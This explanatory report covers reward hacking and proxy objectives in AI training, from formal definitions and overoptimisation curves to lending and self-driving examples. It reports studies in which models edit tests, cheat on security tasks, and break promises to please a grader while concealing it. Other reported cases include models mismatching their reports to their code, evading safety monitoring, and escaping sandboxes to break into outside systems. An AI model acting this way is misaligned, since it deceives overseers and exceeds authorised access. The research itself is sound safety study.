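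Leaving something out of an objective does not always cause trouble. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the value of cleaning the kitchen can offset a difference in reward but never exceed it.

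Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, or rules of behaviour, that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, policies π and π′ exist such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under the two rewards. They prove that if the system may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically or in which one reward treats every policy as equal.

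Even the robot's better reward, which counts the attic and bedroom, can be hacked when policies can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic and bedroom 45% of the time each. The first robot earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0.9, but the owner values their work at 1 and 1.9. However, if the possible policies are limited to a finite list with at least two that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

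Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. A robot that maximised the reward for the attic and bedroom would clean both, giving the owner at least 2 out of a possible 3. Their definition counts any reversed pair, including pairs that training would never encounter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and a proxy is hackable only if maximising it produces less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what a lender needs to know when it considers replacing its current rule.

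### Why true quality rises and then falls

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons of answers to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and its mistakes can be systematic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

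*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how such a mistake can stay harmless until optimisation becomes strong. A model gives one of three answers. The first two have a 49% chance each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2% chance and a quality of 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

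| Optimisation strength (1/λ) | Chance of the third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the reward rises mostly because the model chooses the best answer over the mediocre one. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, the model can raise the reward further only by giving the bad answer more often. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress throughout.

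Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in real language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to increase the proxy's score.

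They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimised model's probabilities P with the original model's probabilities Q. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-n sampling it is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed

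d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held up well.

The gold score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

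Bell-curve noise alone cannot make true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might give longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. The experiment cannot show how much quality people would have perceived, because the gold model stood in for them. Human judges can also prefer answers that only look good.

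### What later work has confirmed and added

Some newer training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

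Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, and the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra optimisation therefore stops helping once K reaches about ln M. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

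Tests of the rule used a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The first two figures are too close for this test alone to settle the exact formula, but results for larger proxies favoured √ln M more clearly. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain the language model. The theory is also better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse, because its proxy makes the best possible use of the data, while a real reward model can make systematic mistakes.

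*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers much more capable systems, such as a hypothetical one that manages the software for a power grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could cut outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. The danger comes from the system's competence, because an incompetent system could do neither.

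Under certain conditions, a highly capable system that maximises a fixed objective about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal usually ends much worse than acting at random. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same group of similar outcomes. People's preferences generalise more broadly than that, so the proof shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

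### Why proxies often work anyway

Proxies can still be useful. OpenAI wrote in its account of the boat race that they often work well, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had so far usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality improved substantially before it fell. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, "Goldilocks' Law". If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then even a small amount of information about what designers want allows some proxy to beat the starting point, provided that optimisation is limited enough. The result does not guarantee this for any particular proxy.

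Moderate optimisation of a proxy is most likely to help when the proxy's large errors are rare and unrelated to true quality, the candidates resemble the cases on which designers checked the proxy, whatever the proxy omits is not easy to sacrifice, and the people it scores find it hard to fake a good result. A lender that uses a default model to move its cut-off from 15% to 16% meets these conditions much better than one that searches millions of possible loan terms for the highest predicted profit, because it is still choosing among familiar loans. The search may settle on terms that no borrower has ever had.

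### Ways to limit optimisation

A common remedy is to keep the optimised system close to a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models often reduce the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from that policy. A lender could limit how many of its usual decisions a new model may reverse. Both keep the system among cases where the proxy's accuracy is better known.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail if errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds a large number t is 1/t³. A model that gives such an answer a fraction 10/t of the time raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is roughly (10/t) × ln(10t²), which is 0.02 when t is 10,000 and 0.0003 when t is a million. The model can therefore gain a lot of reward while behaving almost as before, with no improvement in true quality.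 If the errors followed a standard bell curve, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed rewards. Even a search for high-scoring text found nothing that would give much reward while keeping KL divergence low. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models' errors are light-tailed too. The proof that light-tailed errors avoid this particular failure also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. Designers can rule out the failure by capping the reward, just as a lender could cap recorded incomes at a plausible maximum.

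Another remedy is early stopping, which ends the search before the proxy reaches its maximum. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not produce better answers at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Knowing when to stop requires measuring true quality, which can be slow. A lender optimising predicted profit might wait a year or more to learn that actual profit had peaked.

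Designers can also update the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can keep helping if people regularly revise the objective to cover what currently matters most, provided the system does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Alternatively, the system could hold everything outside the objective constant, but that requires knowing what those things are. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh feedback before each, would add βd ln(k) to the final quality. This assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, and it cannot hold for unlimited rounds.

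Using several proxies helps if their errors differ. In the first example, a loan scoring 2 on one noisy proxy was worth 1. If the lender averages two proxies with independent errors of that size, a loan with an average score of 2 is worth 1.33. If the two proxies have identical errors, it is still worth only 1. Averaging also protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors, because one enormous error can dominate the average. Taking the lower of the two scores is safer, because a bad loan then scores well only if both proxies overrate it. According to *PIRA* (2025), combining several reward models has made language-model training only partly more robust, while methods that keep a model close to its preference data often miss possible improvements.

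## What objectives are language models trained on, and do they come to pursue them?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, then reward answers that people prefer, that pass an automatic check, and that meet written criteria. A false answer can score well at every stage. Even a perfect objective would not determine what the model does after training, because training selects behaviour that scores well on the training cases, and a model can reach the same score for different reasons. Recent experiments suggest that some models learn to aim at whatever they expect a grader to reward, even when they have learned that their developers prefer something else.

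### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train the model on an enormous collection of documents to minimise log loss on the token that actually comes next. The losses for a whole document add up to −ln of the probability that the model gave the document, so training pushes the model to match how often each piece of text occurs.

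As in default prediction, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. For a language model, these are the frequencies of different pieces of text. If 70% of the documents that answer some question repeat the same mistake, the best possible predictor makes that mistake 70% of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining produces false statements even when everything in the training text is true, so cleaning up the documents would not be enough. Suppose that 90% of documents that mention someone's birthday give a date and 10% say that it is unknown. A model with no information about a particular person minimises its expected loss by answering "unknown" 10% of the time and spreading the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. Its expected loss is then 5.6, compared with 9.5 if it answered "unknown" 99% of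 the time. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives a wrong date about nine times in ten.

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their general proof connects writing to the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

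error rate in the model's own text ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that cut-off. Minimising log loss tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If a perfectly calibrated model gets 30% of the test wrong, at least 59% of its answers about birthdays are false.

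They also give a way to use the training text to estimate a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

False answers are not inevitable. A program with a table of stored answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. But it would predict text very poorly, so developers need objectives other than text prediction to move a model toward saying "I don't know" instead of answering falsely.

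### Learning what people prefer

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players from their results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

An answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points more should win 88%. Training minimises log loss on the recorded choices, so the reward model is a predictor, much like a model that predicts loan defaults. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

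Developers then train the language model to raise its score without moving too far from the model they started with. If π is the new model and π₀ the starting one, a common objective is the average over the new model's answers of

r(answer) − β × ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

The second term, averaged, is β times the KL divergence described in the previous section. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one. If the old model was equally likely to give two answers, and people prefer the first 73% of the time, the new model that maximises the objective gives the first 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.25. A small β can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour.

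The formula also leaves out how strongly raters prefer an answer. If 60 raters slightly prefer one answer and 40 find it offensive, the reward model learns only that it wins 60% of the time. Raters can also judge only what they can see. They may prefer a confident explanation of why a bank refused a loan, even if it is wrong, to an admission that the bank has not given a reason. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but those are errors that a rater has a fair chance of spotting.

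In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also contained other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

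The model had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the model. The trial was weak evidence that the new reward was sound, because its users were giving much the same kind of approval that the reward counted.

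In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy on relentless training to improve measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. The GPT-4o case is consistent with his claim about user approval. Acemoglu also suspects that each round of training for a narrow task distorts the whole model in unpredictable ways, but says it is impossible to know for sure.

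### Checkable answers and written rubrics

For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model without relying on human opinion, by checking whether its final answer matches a known one or its code passes a set of tests. Flattery does not increase this reward, and a program can check millions of attempts at little expense.

The reward depends only on what the program checks. Code that passes ten tests can still fail on an eleventh case, and a model with access to the test files can pass by changing them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests without supervising how they did it, and both learned to edit the tests.

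For work with no single right answer, developers can write a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) and have another language model mark the work against it. A rubric for a letter refusing a loan might give three points for stating the reason, one for a polite tone and one for brevity. A letter with an invented reason could get full marks if the marking model had no access to the lender's records. Changing the rubric to say "the true reason" would not help unless someone also gave the marking model those records.

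Kalai and colleagues point out the same weakness in published tests. Several use language models to mark answers, and these models sometimes accept a wrong answer because it sounds right. One of these tests, WildBench, has a rubric that scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 5% confident in its best guess, its expected score is 0.05 points for guessing and zero for answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model's confidence is above zero.

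Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. The lender's break-even rule has the same form. At Book B's prices a default costs five times what a repayment earns, so lending is like answering under a penalty of five points, and the lender should approve only applicants with at least a five-in-six chance of repaying.

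Suppose two versions of a model have the same knowledge, with 95% confidence in their answers to 60 of 100 questions and 30% confidence on the other 40. One version answers every question, while the other outputs "I don't know" for those 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Score if it always answers | Score if it skips the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | **69** | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 38 | **54** |
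| 3 | 75% | −24 | **48** |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | **30** |

The guessing version gives 31 wrong answers and the other gives three. With no penalty, the guesser still comes out 12 points ahead.

Most popular tests don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit. Developers don't have to train models on these evaluations, but they compete on the results. A training reward that gives one point or nothing for a checkable answer directly creates the same incentive to guess.

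Stating the threshold t in the question matters as much as the penalty. A model given t can answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below, and so score as well as its knowledge allows on every version of the test. If t is not stated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to state their thresholds, because a few specialised tests of honesty would have little influence while many others reward bluffing.

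The remedy depends on the model being able to estimate reasonably well how likely its answers are to be correct. Pretraining tends to develop this ability, because log loss rewards accurate probabilities, but later training can damage it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

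### When several goals fit the same training

The developers in the boat race described earlier made a mistake in the reward, but a program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported the experiment in 2022. They rewarded a program for getting the coin, which in training always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same rewards as getting the coin throughout training, so training did not favour getting the coin.

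*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia-detection model that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. A model that predicts loan defaults could make the same mistake by relying on the branch where people applied. If one branch had always served safer customers, the branch code would predict repayment well until the lender closed that branch and sent its customers to another.

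The usual fix is to make training more varied. If the coin is sometimes on the left, running right no longer earns full reward, so the two goals earn different rewards. But Højmark and colleagues point out that varied training cannot expose the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. They use "grader" for any automated process that scores a model's output. A model that pursues this goal competently gets full reward in every training case, however varied the cases are.

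### Is reward the thing a model pursues?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a system trained to maximise reward does not necessarily pursue reward. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses reward to determine how to change the model's parameters, strengthening whatever internal processes led to a rewarded action. The resulting model need not represent reward, let alone plan to get more of it. For example, reward made the CoinRun program better at running right, but there is no sign that the program represented reward.

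Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward. But they argue that modern language models, unlike the CoinRun program, can learn a good deal about how developers train and test them, and so can form the concept of a grader. Working out what the grader checks is also useful in almost every training task, whereas running right is useful only in certain games. More training should therefore make a model more likely to find this strategy and keep using it.

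Turner's argument shows that researchers can't assume a model will seek reward. This reply is consistent with that, but gives a reason to expect reward-seeking under particular conditions. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing what a model expects its grader to reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

### An experiment on what models expect their graders to reward

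Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

Researchers trained language models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher marks for one coding style, while users preferred the opposite style. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped, then compared the code that the two copies wrote. They could not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because capable models can recognise the set-up as a test. Given such a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

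The two preferences must conflict for the model's code to show whether it is serving the grader or the user. In early trials with only one preference, a model that learned of the grader's preference could reasonably infer that users shared it, and would then write the same code in either case.

They repeated this with three features of coding style and two other sources of preferences, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. They retrained 36 copies of each saved version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users, leadership or EU law. The balance among those other three sources changed comparatively little, though it should have shifted too if later versions had merely learned the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and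 mixed on the other two.

Coding style is harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

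| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the right-hand condition, the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished at all costs, but the grader rewarded honesty, and the late version kept its promise nine times in ten. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late version wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure but that the grader would only run the tests. It then broke its promise without telling the user.

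The results are strong evidence about this one training run. They are weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers normally add safety training to those models and because the tasks tested here were short. The promise test also resembled situations in the documents, which may have made it easier for the model to apply their contents.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method by training three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and then trying to recover each model's target. They succeeded for the grader and the leadership on all four main sets of tasks. The model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of them, perhaps because the original model already did. An error of this sort could exaggerate how strongly a model favours the grader, but it would not easily explain why that preference grew during training.

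They also tested the two Redwood models that had learned to edit their tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The documents did not cover test editing, so these models appear to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

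A model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives, because both kinds of model would follow the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first motive more likely in current models. The distinction matters most when no one is scoring the model. A model that seeks reward for its own sake then has none to pursue, while one with a further goal has no reason to keep behaving well.

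### What cheating in training can lead to

A model that edits its tests is harder to tolerate if it also misbehaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic paper which found that training on blatant reward hacking increased misbehaviour in situations unlike those in training. Changing the instructions to permit the hack partly prevented this.

For its later study *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic trained a large model, the size of its Opus models, on 80 environments from its real training process that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They describe it as willing to do harmful things for reward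 within a single task but otherwise well behaved.

That is a narrower failure than a model with long-term plans of its own, but it can still do damage. The researchers chose the 80 environments because a model could cheat in them, so the study shows what heavy exposure to bad rewards can do. Ordinary training should contain fewer such environments, but ordinary models have behaved in similar ways. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

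The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a security test. Acemoglu quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Other agents' behavior strongly influences whether a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

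Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Because Vaid randomised what agents saw, the differences show that exposure increased cheating. Each model's training objective was the same throughout, so knowing it would not have been enough to predict how often the model cheated.

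### Do newer models cheat less?

Evidence from mid-2026 was discouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 security tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. When they cheated, they searched the web for published solutions or read the answers from the test's own files. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

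Later results look better for some developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives further figures.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
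|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning evidently does not make every model cheat often. But the table mainly compares developers, and it does not show that models in general are improving. Its rates are also not directly comparable with those from the security tests, where the tasks were harder and the models could sometimes access the answers.

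A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. Developers can penalise only the cheating they find, and Baum (2026) explains in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* why penalising detected violations differs from penalising all violations.

Tentative evidence suggests that one of the best performers is sensitive in this way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

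| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less whether or not the prompt mentioned a test, so some of the improvement does not depend on being told about one. But half of the 46-point gap between the two models in the right-hand column appears only when the prompt mentions a test. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the researcher later became less sure how to interpret it. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost never to cheat. Automatic graders had marked some runs as cheating, but these looked like false alarms until closer inspection showed that the model's innocent descriptions of its solutions did not match the code.

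## How can designers find and test a better objective?

Designers can catch many bad objectives before training a model by describing a few possible policies and checking whether the objective ranks them sensibly. They can also infer an objective from people's choices, or refuse to use a model until there is statistical evidence that it meets a constraint. Experiments provide good evidence that some of these methods expose flaws or prevent specified harms, but there is much less evidence that they improve systems in everyday use.

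### How a business aim becomes a target

An objective often starts as a vague business aim, and the available data strongly influence what it becomes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project that one of the two researchers observed during six months of fieldwork at a US company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted car loans but had poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

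Staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Dealers had different rules, so the team first planned to predict which dealer would finance each person, but few dealers shared their decisions. It then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges, such as 476–525. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team tried to predict who scored above 500. Many people's ranges straddled the cut-off, and the models did little better than chance, so the company halted the project.

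Each substitution was reasonable, but together they changed who could benefit. Someone with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed similar people under the first plan, but CarCorp would have treated that person as a bad lead under the second. The first plan may not have been fairer, though, because it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated these effects. They describe only this project in detail, but they saw similar patterns in several others at the company.

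A written record would make such substitutions easier to notice. Enni and Assent recommend that developers state what data a model will use, what task it will perform, why they are building it and where people will use it. A lender could also record each step from "good borrower" to "less than 90 days late within two years", and the reason for it. Enni and Assent illustrate their method with a fictitious project, which shows how to use it but not whether it leads to better models. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes checking whether the target predicts related outcomes. For example, a lender could check whether 90-day lateness predicts how much money the lender eventually loses.

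### Ranking imagined policies

A designer can test an objective without any software by ranking a few policies by judgement, ranking them again by the objective, and comparing the two rankings. The list should include approving nobody and approving everybody, because an objective that leaves out one side of a trade-off will often rank one of these first.

Suppose a lender with Book B's prices has 400 applicants, in four equal groups with default rates of 1%, 5%, 14% and 20%. It could instead make 300 loans on Book C's terms to people who all work for the same employer.

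| Policy | Lender's own ranking | Average defaults | Average loans repaid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all but the 20% group | 1 | 20 | 280 | $216,000 |
| Approve everybody | 2 | 40 | 360 | $192,000 |
| Approve only the 1% group | 3 | 1 | 99 | $112,800 |
| Approve nobody | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Lend to one employer's staff | 5 | 15 | 285 | $252,000 |

Minimising defaults puts "approve nobody" first, and maximising repaid loans puts "approve everybody" first. Average profit ranks the first four policies as the lender does, but it puts the single-employer policy at the top, even though that policy would lose $1.8 million in one year out of twenty. The lender finds this last flaw only if someone thinks to put the policy on the list, so an objective that passes the test may still be wrong.

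### What such tests found in self-driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied similar tests to published reward functions. The researchers reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by trial and error and examined 10 closely. For nine of the 10, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one that stays parked. The car that crashed earned more than the parked car in seven of the nine, although one of those was for a racing game, where safety matters less. The reward used with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage.

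The other two rewards passed that test, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they tolerated. Let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Then

R(parked) = p × R(arrive) + (1 − p) × R(crash)

which rearranges to

p = [R(parked) − R(crash)] / [R(arrive) − R(crash)]

A reward for crossing intersections gave about −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for arriving and −10.1 for crashing, so driving and staying parked score equally when p, the chance of arriving, is 9.1/10.9, or 83%. That means a crash on about one trip in six or, because the trips were only about 20 metres long, a crash every 0.11 km. The break-even rate for the other reward was a crash every 1.02 km. According to Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, even that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. The calculations depend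 on assumptions about speed and distance, but these would have to be wildly wrong to explain a difference that large.

In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward covered ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as results. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can hide a bad reward. The car may drive well only because training has not yet produced a way to exploit the reward, so longer training or a better learning method could make it drive worse.

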